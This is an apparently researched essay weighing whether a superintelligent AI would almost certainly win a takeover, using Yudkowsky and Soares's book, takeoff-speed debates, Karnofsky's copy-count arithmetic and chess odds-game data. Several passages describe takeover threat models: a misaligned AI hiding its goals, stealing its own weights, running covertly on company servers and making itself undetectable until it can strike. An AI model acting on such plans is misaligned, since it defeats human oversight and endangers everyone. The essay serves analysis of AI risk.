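# Would a superintelligent AI almost certainly succeed at taking over, and does the argument need a sudden jump in capability?

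## What the claim says

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than every human at almost every mental task or, in the strong sense of the word, better than humanity collectively. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. Researchers disagree about whether people could stop a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human ones, and about how sure anyone can be of the answer.

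Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, give the most confident answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their thesis that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They mean this literally. They think the outcome can be "an easy call" even though they don't claim to know when or by what sequence of events it would happen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes that phrase in his *Book Review*, would put "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees.

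The worry goes back at least to Alan Turing. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recounts that in 1951 he imagined thinking machines able to "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. The present argument took shape in the 2000s. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence, then grew alarmed at the prospect. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, his essays up to 2008 argued that AI would become better than people at AI research, each improvement would speed up the next, and the process would end in a single system that exceeded all humans combined and had no use for them. Yudkowsky (2008) also wrote a chapter on AI for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Late that year he and the economist Robin Hanson debated how likely such a takeoff was, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky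 AI-Foom Debate* documents the exchange. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the ideas systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014), which supplied much of the vocabulary. The 2025 book presents the argument to general readers. Collier complains that it has whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want and very little on how one would come about.

### Takeover, extinction and misalignment

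Takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes, in a way humans cannot reverse. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses the word only for cases where AI systems themselves actively seize power, which excludes a human clique using AI to rule everybody else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a different process, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking bit by bit and people's control over the economy, culture and the state weakens as a result. That loss of control could be just as permanent, but it doesn't require any AI to defeat humans in a conflict, so it is only partly relevant to the question here.

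A takeover may or may not include human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count extinction only when every living human has disappeared. They distinguish it from irreversible collapse, where civilisation can never recover, and from permanent disempowerment, where people may live on in material comfort but have lost any real say over the future. They insist that each of these outcomes needs its own argument. People live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some would adapt, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone.

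Bales distinguishes more finely between the losses survivors might suffer. AI systems might control what people do, deprive them of the means to build a decent life, or take over the decisions that shape civilisation. He also points out that showing AI systems would gain vast power does not show that humans would lose theirs, and that writers on the subject tend not to argue for the second claim. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting AI that strong is speculative.

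Many discussions group these outcomes together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts extinction and permanent disempowerment under a single "extinction doctrine". That is reasonable in a survey of opinion but less helpful for working out what an argument proves. Yudkowsky and Soares assert extinction in the title of their book, but many of the arguments for extinction, if they work, establish only takeover.

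A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want, whether or not it is malicious. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* gives the definition that matters for takeover, under which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Such a system would have a reason to hide its goals until people could no longer interfere.

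Bostrom called the winning position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to be safe from whatever attacks might still come.

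### Three claims in one title

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" packs together three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately.

1. The threshold claim: some level of capability exists at which an AI would win if it tried to take over.
2. The arrival claim: any superintelligence, or at least the first one, is at that level.
3. The disaster claim: building a superintelligence therefore ends in disaster, with near certainty.

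The threshold claim is the easiest to grant. Even Collier, who thinks the book's argument fails, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination. Some people outside that group disagree. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Bales cites, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

The threshold claim is also true by definition if "superintelligence" just means an AI able to take over, but then we learn nothing about the world from it. The difficult questions become whether anyone will build such an AI, and whether the systems that companies and newspapers end up calling superintelligent will be able to take over.

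*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason magazine, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "a linguistic sleight of hand" that builds the conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The charge is about half right. Early in the book they write of an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which leaves open whether good thinking is enough to defeat armies. Later they define superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes every human at nearly all problems of prediction and of "steering", which means bringing about a chosen outcome. Taking over the world against resistance is clearly a steering problem, so this definition does contain some of the conclusion. It doesn't contain all of it, because no single human could take over the world either, and an AI could be much better at it than any human and still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares also limit the definition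 to problems with room for substantial improvement on human performance, which leaves open how much room there is when the problem is taking over the world.

The threshold claim is that there is a lowest level of capability, *c\**, at which an AI would win. The arrival claim is that the first superintelligence has a capability of at least *c\**. The arrival claim needs its own argument, because *c\** could exist and be arbitrarily high. An AI slightly better than the best human at everything is a superintelligence in the weak sense, but it would face more than eight billion people who hold nearly all the world's weapons, money and machinery. Nothing so far shows whether its capability would reach *c\**.

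The level of capability an AI would need to take over also isn't fixed. Kraus describes several ways to raise it. Companies could guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) against theft, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes. According to Bales, the level would be lower in a world that had already embedded huge numbers of AI systems in its armies and economy.

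The claim also depends on whether "the AI" acts as a single unit. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter about decisive advantage, observes that all the copies of an AI could together outproduce the rest of humanity and still not be a strategic unit, because different parties might control different copies, as usually happens with new technologies. In the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely.

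Yudkowsky and Soares's own story suggests a way around some of this. Three chapters of their book follow a fictional AI called Sable. According to Kraus's summary, Sable steals its own weights, gets access to biology labs and starts a pandemic, and only then improves itself into a true superintelligence. An AI below the level at which it would win outright can still take over if it reaches that level before anyone stops it. This saves the conclusion but makes the argument depend on the path of capability growth, specifically how long the AI takes to reach that level and what everyone else has by then.

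The disaster claim requires still more. The AI has to be misaligned, it has to attempt a takeover, the attempt has to succeed, and the result has to be as bad as claimed. If each step has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 66 percent. Those would be appalling odds, but they are far from near certainty, which requires every step to be nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares do hold something like that about misalignment, at least, since they call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

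The word "anyone" in the book's title suggests a higher risk, because if several groups build superintelligences, the whole chain of events could follow from any of them. At 66 percent each, five independent attempts would bring the risk above 99 percent, unless people stopped building or an early system with good goals prevented the later ones. A reader could therefore doubt that the first superintelligence would kill everyone and still think the title roughly correct in the long run.

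### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

Much of the dispute is about how AI gets from weak to overwhelming, and two properties of that path are easy to confuse.

Takeoff speed is the calendar time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff takes days to months. Bostrom defined "fast" as minutes to days and "slow" as decades to centuries, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Christiano measures speed by economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, which would still be very fast by historical standards, world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year.

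A discontinuity, or jump, occurs when capability rises far above what the earlier trend predicted, with few or no systems in between. The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. AI Impacts (2015) puts the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts nuclear weapons roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram. Guns, by contrast, improved without a large jump. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* traces them from early models that were worse than crossbows, through the arquebus and the musket, to the rifle. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses bacteria in a dish as an example of growth that is smooth but still alarming.

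| | Smooth | Jumpy |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Guns: centuries of small improvements | The Great Eastern (1858): one enormous ship in a trade where sizes otherwise crept up |
| **Fast** | Bacteria that double every hour: invisible for a day or two, then all over the dish within hours | Nuclear weapons (1945): thousands of years' worth of explosive power in one step |

The cells are less certain than they look, because whether something counts as a jump depends on the curve assumed and the quantity measured. If one assumes linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876, each equal to ten to a hundred years of progress on the earlier trend. When AI Impacts fits a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential, it finds no jump of more than ten years. The choice of measure matters too, since nuclear weapons were a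 huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but no clear advance in explosive power per dollar.

Whether AI capability appears to jump can depend on whether it is plotted against time or against research effort. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind assume that general capability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but they don't assume it will rise smoothly over time. If AI takes over AI research, they expect that capability may well shoot up when plotted against time. But research effort would shoot up too, because AI would be supplying it, so the same progress plotted against effort would show no jump.

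People who find gradual growth reassuring usually hope it will provide both time to react and intermediate systems to learn from. A fast, smooth rise would produce those systems but leave very little time to study them. A slow rise that ends in a jump would allow years to prepare, but researchers would have no system closely resembling the dangerous AI to study beforehand. The DeepMind researchers' safety plan relies on intermediate systems, though they concede that the time may be so short that AI would have to do much of the safety work itself.

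Critics argue that near certainty about doom depends on a sudden jump in capability, because only a jump from manageable to overwhelming AI would leave people no intermediate systems to practise on. If capability rises through many intermediate systems, developers can learn, build defences and correct mistakes as they go. Collier and Kraus both think Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than their argument justifies.

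Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument doesn't need a sudden jump in capability. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they call a very rapid self-improvement loop "decently likely", but they assume only that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. They write that it matters little how quickly this happens. That is a fair reply about speed, but the critics' complaint is mainly about the intermediate systems, which continuous progress would produce however fast it was. On that point, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a separate argument, that lessons from AIs too weak to take over may not apply to the first one that can.

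## Why a large enough lead in intelligence is expected to win

Nobody has seen a superintelligence in a conflict, so the case that one would win relies on physics, analogy and arithmetic. It begins with Yudkowsky and Soares's broad definition of intelligence as prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of their book's online supplement, compares the word "intelligence" to "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn another kind of energy into motion. Very different systems can likewise predict or steer. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries.

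This definition covers much more than academic ability. *Isn't intelligence overrated?* answers the objection that nerds don't run the world by pointing out that charisma comes from the brain as much as engineering talent does, and it defines intelligence as everything that separates humans from mice. That is a fair reply, but a definition this broad already assumes part of the conclusion, so the argument has to rest on the particular advantages a machine could have.

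### What an AI would have that people don't

The easiest advantage to quantify is speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, generously to the brain, that it takes a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural spike. Then:

10⁹ steps per second ÷ 10³ steps per spike ÷ 10² spikes per second = 10⁴

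Machine thought could run 10,000 times faster than human thought on chips that already exist. This figure describes what physics permits and isn't a measurement of any actual AI. A real system might need a far longer sequence of steps for each thought, and it would lose time moving data around.

MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, uses the same figure to describe a minimum. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. They would do about 190 years of thinking in one week. MIRI rounds this to two hundred years of scientific progress, which is more than the arithmetic supports, because experiments don't run faster when the experimenter thinks faster. MIRI concedes this a few lines later. Calling this a minimum is also odd, since a superintelligence in the weak sense might think no faster than people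 do.

Copying may matter more than speed. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, whereas a finished model can duplicate itself in minutes, and each copy starts with everything the original knew. AIs could also store far more than a person can remember and keep more of it in mind at once. Copies could pass experiences to one another directly, without the meetings and contracts that people use to work together. Their cooperation isn't automatic, though, because copies of one model may have different instructions and information. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* calls getting them to work together towards a single goal the most important "hard step" in the story of Sable.

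An AI's advantage would also depend on the quality of its thinking, which nobody knows how to measure in advance. MIRI argues that evolution has barely begun to explore the possible designs for a mind and worked under odd constraints. For example, the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, while a company that wants a bigger AI can connect more chips. People have underestimated machines before. Mowshowitz recalls that many people called it crazy when Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Google DeepMind then solved much more of the problem with a system that was nowhere near superintelligent. That is a good reason to distrust confident statements about what AI can't do, but it is one success in one field of science, and a conflict with people who are fighting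 back is a different kind of problem.

### From thinking to force

An AI starts out as a program on somebody else's computers, with no hands, property or legal standing. *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is about how such a program could threaten people.

The basic argument is that an AI can use one kind of power to gain another. If it can do skilled work remotely, it can earn money to hire people and rent computers. It can also persuade people it can't pay and break into computers it can't rent. With more computers, it can run more copies of itself to do more work, including research. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect much of an AI's power to come from new technology. Finally, the AI can gain the means to use force by developing weapons or taking control of existing ones.

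The early links are plausible. Mowshowitz's example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with about 250,000 followers on Twitter and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million. It had a human creator behind it, and the cryptocurrency may be hard to spend, but the case shows that an AI can receive money. There is no similar precedent for the later links.

MIRI says that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and that only one has to succeed. If ten independent attempts each had a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because they would meet the same defenders and depend on many of the same hidden resources. If somebody discovered the first attempt, the others would probably fail too, so having ten would be little better than having one.

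The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this argument misunderstands power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, he writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), then Donald Trump is the most intelligent person in the world and Stalin may have been the most intelligent ever. He thinks such people are powerful because they have the authority and trust to get huge numbers of others to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, and he doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

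Counting charisma as intelligence doesn't help here, because much of a president's power comes from the office. A president who loses an election is just as intelligent the next morning but far less powerful. An AI would start without such an office. It might gain one, since companies and governments give authority to systems that do good work, but that depends on what people choose to give it. Patel's British example, however, makes his argument less reassuring. If power belongs to large groups of capable people who cooperate, an AI that can copy itself and share its memories might become such a group, as one of his readers points out in a comment on the essay.

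### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Sceptics often ask how exactly the AI would win. Yudkowsky's answer comes from an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, in which he imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky can't predict either man's moves, because if he could, he would be as good at chess as they are. He still expects the game to end in one of the huge number of positions that are wins for Kasparov. The better he thinks Kasparov is than Mr. G, the more probability he puts on those positions and the less on draws and losses.

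His second example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he knows it will end up at the airport. To predict this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where they started.

This does answer the objection that no one can name the winning move. Being unable to name it is no evidence that it doesn't exist, and a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human critic can write down. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore entitled to leave out the details.

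But the argument also requires reason to believe that the agent can reach the goal, and in Yudkowsky's examples that reason comes from experience. Kasparov had beaten many grandmasters, and people drive to airports every day. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a thermostat, which lets us predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will switch on. But if the thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a hard winter with the windows open, the room won't reach that temperature, because the boiler isn't powerful enough. To predict the outcome from the goal, we have to know that the system has enough power over its surroundings to overcome whatever works against it.

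This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the rules give both players equal armies and let them make any legal move they think of. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that defending should be harder in real life than in chess, because there are many more kinds of attack. That is plausible, but real life also has more ways for a good plan to go wrong, including accidents and facts that nobody has observed yet, and the two sides don't start with equal forces.

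### The cavalry regiment

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern military. The cavalrymen would lose to weapons they had no concept of, such as guided missiles. MIRI makes the same point with an eleventh-century army facing a twenty-first-century one.

The modern soldiers would almost certainly win, but the cavalrymen were no less intelligent. The modern side's advantage comes from nearly two centuries of accumulated science, and from the factories, fuel and training that turn science into an army. The comparison therefore shows that a large technological lead wins, but it assumes that the AI already has one, with the weapons already built. An AI that started with only superior intelligence would have to do the equivalent of those two centuries of work and then manufacture the results before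 anyone stopped it. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking might take a week, but the laboratory work and manufacturing would take longer.

A lead much shorter than two centuries may be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to argue that 20 to 30 years is sufficient. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and still lost. But the American-led coalition also had far larger economies behind it and spent months moving its forces into place without much interference.

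Small groups have sometimes won with much smaller advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the Spanish conquistadors, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for superintelligence, adds the Normans. In 1066 a few thousand Normans, with their allies, beat the army of a much larger kingdom at Hastings, then reorganized landholding, law and church offices so that their own people held power. These are better analogies than the cavalry regiment because the winners were badly outnumbered at first and had only modest advantages, though they did arrive armed. Hernán Cortés, who led the conquest of the Aztecs, also needed local allies and considerable luck, and a determined attack lasting several days could have destroyed his whole force. We remember the expeditions that conquered empires better than the ones that disappeared, so we can't judge from famous conquests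 how often such attempts succeed.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argues separately that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He thinks that even if AIs could do only what a skilled human can do from a computer, they could win if they worked together to overthrow humanity, for whatever reason, because there could be so many of them.

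His estimate depends on the fact that training an AI takes vastly more computing than running it. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computing a human-level AI might need. He assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that went into training could then run the AI for

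10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years.

Split across copies, that is more than 300 million AI workers for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and to more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. He thinks the number of copies could soon reach billions, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more cheaply.

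The result depends on its inputs, and the training figure now looks high. Going by public estimates, the largest training runs so far have probably used closer to 10²⁷ operations. His figure for the computation needed to run a model looks more accurate. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so one with five trillion active parameters, writing ten tokens a second, would use about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

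| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million |
| 10²⁷ (nearer today's largest runs) | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 |

If today's training runs were enough to produce a human-level AI, the computing used for one run could supply a year's labour from the staff of a large company, a thousand times less than Karnofsky calculated. More copies than that could run at once. If training took three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 million copies for as long as they stayed switched on. The AI industry also has much more hardware than any single training run uses, though chips tend to work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training. A fair range for today is hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of copies,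 which would be a formidable workforce but wouldn't outnumber humanity. An AI that needed less computing to train would start with fewer copies in this calculation, but it would also arrive sooner and more people could build one.

Karnofsky agrees that AIs would have a harder time taking over if people could unplug them. He thinks they would need property where they could run safely, which human allies might hold for them, or they might keep using a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. From there they could build up resources until they were strong enough to win openly. He expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous, since it will be profitable.

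The weak point is the premise that the AIs act together. Karnofsky assumes this to isolate the question of who would win, and when pressed he says only that the chance seems at least reasonably high if similar methods produced them all. If they don't act together, Grace's point about copies in different hands applies, and the three hundred million AIs aren't a single force. If they do, his argument needs no leap in intelligence and is compatible with gradual growth, so critics who think the whole case for takeover depends on a sudden jump have to answer this version as well.

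### How much smarter is smart enough?

A smarter AI is almost certain to win only if its lead in intelligence is large, it can use that lead in time, and the defenders' resources don't cancel it out.

Chess shows how large the gap may have to be. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

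In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 800 points gives 99 percent. At his peak, Kasparov was about 350 points above the minimum rating for a grandmaster, which gives 88 percent. So even one of the greatest players in history, in a game with equal pieces and no random element, was not almost certain to beat a weak grandmaster. Stockfish would be almost certain to beat a human amateur. Nobody has a rating scale for conflicts between an AI and a civilisation, and someone can agree that a superintelligence would be much smarter than us without agreeing that its advantage would be equivalent to 800 points.

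On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made a more cautious claim than the book's title. He described a superintelligence as far above us as we are above ants and said that it would "in principle, probably" give a decisive advantage over everyone else. This was a spoken aside, so one shouldn't read too much into it. The gap he describes is also enormous, and the first superintelligence might have a much smaller lead.

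A lead in thinking helps an AI take over only if the AI can turn it into other advantages before people respond. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI that had one hour before someone cut the power could do almost 14 months of thinking, but it would still have only an hour to move money, persuade anyone or build anything. At ten times human speed, it would have only ten hours of thinking. An AI that nobody suspects has a much better chance because it can take months to act, which is why the confident versions of the argument rely so heavily on concealment. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself either indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively.

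The chess comparison leaves out the defenders' resources. A strong player who gives away enough pieces at the start will lose to a weaker one, and humanity starts with nearly all the resources. The AI's handicap shrinks as companies and armies come to depend on AI, even if no AI gets smarter. Gradual growth in capability would give people more time both to build defences and to hand resources over to AI.

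## How much disadvantage intelligence can overcome

Stronger chess players have long made uneven matches interesting by removing some of their own pieces before the game starts. This is called giving odds, so "queen odds" means that the stronger side begins without its queen. Odds games measure how large an advantage in resources it takes to cancel a given advantage in skill, which arguments about superintelligence usually leave vague. Chess is very different from a conflict between an AI and humanity, but people have played a great many games of it.

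### An amateur with an extra queen

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts his own rating at about 1100, which makes him a casual player, and that of Stockfish 14 at 3549. The difference is 2449 points, so the Elo formula gives him an expected score in an even game of

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(2449/400)), or about 1 in 1.3 million.

The formula is unreliable across such a wide gap. He suspects his real chance is even lower, roughly the chance of finding a bug in the program by accident.

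He then played Stockfish at the strongest setting on the website Lichess, with pieces missing from its side. With an extra queen he won nine games out of ten, and lost the other by blundering his queen. With two extra bishops he won two games out of four. With an extra rook he lost about 20 games in a row before he got a draw, and needed another 30 or so to win. With an extra knight he tried a few games and lost them all badly.

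From these results he worked out how strong a player would have to be to do as well in an even game.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's lead in material | His win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | about 90% | about 3900 |

The material column uses the standard values of one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The ratings come from running the Elo formula backwards, so a 90 percent score against a 3549 player implies a rating about 380 points higher. For the rook the formula gives nearer 2870 than 2750, but one win in about fifty games is too little evidence to tell those ratings apart. On these figures an extra queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to him, roughly the rating of the world's best human player.

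He avoided obvious blunders and swapped pieces whenever he could. At the start he had 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 percent. Once all the knights and bishops were gone, he had 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. The rook helped less because it starts boxed into a corner and does little until late in the game, by which time Stockfish had usually won back most of the deficit. Similarly, the armies humanity could send against a rogue AI may make no difference if they take too long to deploy.

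titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought the details hardly mattered because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. By that reasoning, titotal points out, it was also obvious that Stockfish would beat him without its queen. He's right about the reasoning. Superior skill by itself doesn't settle who wins, however superior it is. His numbers are another matter, since they come from one amateur and a program that nobody had designed for the job.

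### An engine built for the handicap

Stockfish picks the move that does best against perfect replies. This policy is excellent in an even game, but when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, and the policy does not favor a confusing position over a simple one. A grandmaster giving queen odds to a beginner would refuse to trade pieces, complicate the position and wait for mistakes, whereas Stockfish let titotal trade pieces and win easily.

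Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference using rock-paper-scissors. If you choose each option at random a third of the time, nobody can exploit you, but you also gain nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. To profit from that habit, you have to play paper more than a third of the time, which a cleverer opponent could exploit.

Volunteers for Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, have trained special networks for odds games, which the program starts without some of its pieces. The training used a model of human play, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, so the networks learned where people tend to go wrong. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the resulting bots, writes in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that they try to maximise their chance of winning or drawing against a human of about the level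 the handicap implies. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks, though strong at standard chess, played much worse as more pieces went missing, and sometimes moved as though absent bishops were still on the board.

The special networks do far better. Leela's developers rate the queen-odds bot at 2000 to 2700, depending on how long its opponents have to think. titotal's Lichess rating in games of moderate length was 1600. If the bot's rating in such games is 2000, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 9 percent, whereas he won nine games in ten against Stockfish with the same queen advantage. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on what the stronger side has learned to do.

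Much better players have struggled too, including Hikaru Nakamura, who is among the best in the world at blitz, in which each side has only a few minutes per game. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, describes how Nakamura won his first game with an extra knight, lost the next two, and kept playing for a second win but never got one. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* covers his later match with an extra rook. The table also includes scores from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from a short match at queen odds that Kaufman describes in a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

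| Leela starts without | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 80, blitz | 96%, with no losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | 16, blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 59, blitz | 75% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 14, blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 strong players, average rating 2166 | 31, classical | 71% |
| Queen (the human gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 34, blitz | 14–20 |
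| Queen | Jaan Ehlvest, once world number five, now in his sixties | 4, blitz | 3–1 |

Xiong is the only human in the table with a winning score. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two permitted speeds, and it took several days for anyone to win the prize. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and the runner-up lost 25–32. Leela tended to steer games into blocked positions, where the human couldn't make progress without giving back some of the extra material. Its losses took more than 70 moves on average.

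People blunder in blitz. In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington says that such fast games prove nothing and asks for games with 30 minutes or an hour per player. Kaufman accepts that the bots' ratings would drop by several hundred points in long games. The Jerusalem tournament suggests how large the drop would be. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money to keep them serious, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a single graphics card. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2321, against 2909 in blitz. Time to think was therefore worth nearly 600 points to the humans, about the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes that gradual growth in AI would give people time to respond.

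The way the humans won is less encouraging. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices. No human in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. They began each game in what textbooks would call a completely winning position, and still had to play almost perfectly to win. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that "Playing Leela feels like playing chess while tired." The post also gives reasons to think that Leela's online results overstate its strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, and they are tempted to hurry because Leela replies quickly.

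Leela has limits. One reader of that post had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, and it took him about nine games to beat the bot when it was missing both knights and both bishops. With those pieces gone, Leela could make only a few threats, and near the end he could check them all before each move. So titotal was right that a big enough material lead defeats any amount of skill, but the lead must be much bigger than he found if the engine is trained for such games.

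The size of his error may matter more than the corrected figure. Someone who had used Stockfish to decide how large a lead was safe for an amateur would have been badly wrong once another group trained a program to exploit human mistakes, even though the rules and pieces were the same. The bots are still improving. By December 2025 they had played a million games, and a larger network had added about another 50 points at queen odds, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Companies that test their safeguards against today's AI face a similar problem, because a future system may be much better at finding the errors their staff make.

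On the other hand, Leela got this good by training its networks on enormous numbers of games, in which losing had no consequences. An AI planning a takeover might be able to rehearse parts of the plan, such as persuading individuals or breaking into computers, but it couldn't practise even once against the whole of civilisation.

### A half-minute head start

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks humanity has so many more resources than an AI would that skill hardly matters. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at everything. Even a poor chess player, he says, would beat it if it had only a king and pawns. The Leela results make the chess claim easy to believe.

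Hoel's second example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build an economy and fight in real time. He guesses that great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence if they could start 30 seconds early, because although it might think a hundred times faster, its factories wouldn't speed up to match. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation on Earth. He compares this to a StarCraft game in which the AI has one worker and human bases already cover the whole map. He thinks no strategy could win from that position and that an intelligent AI would know this.

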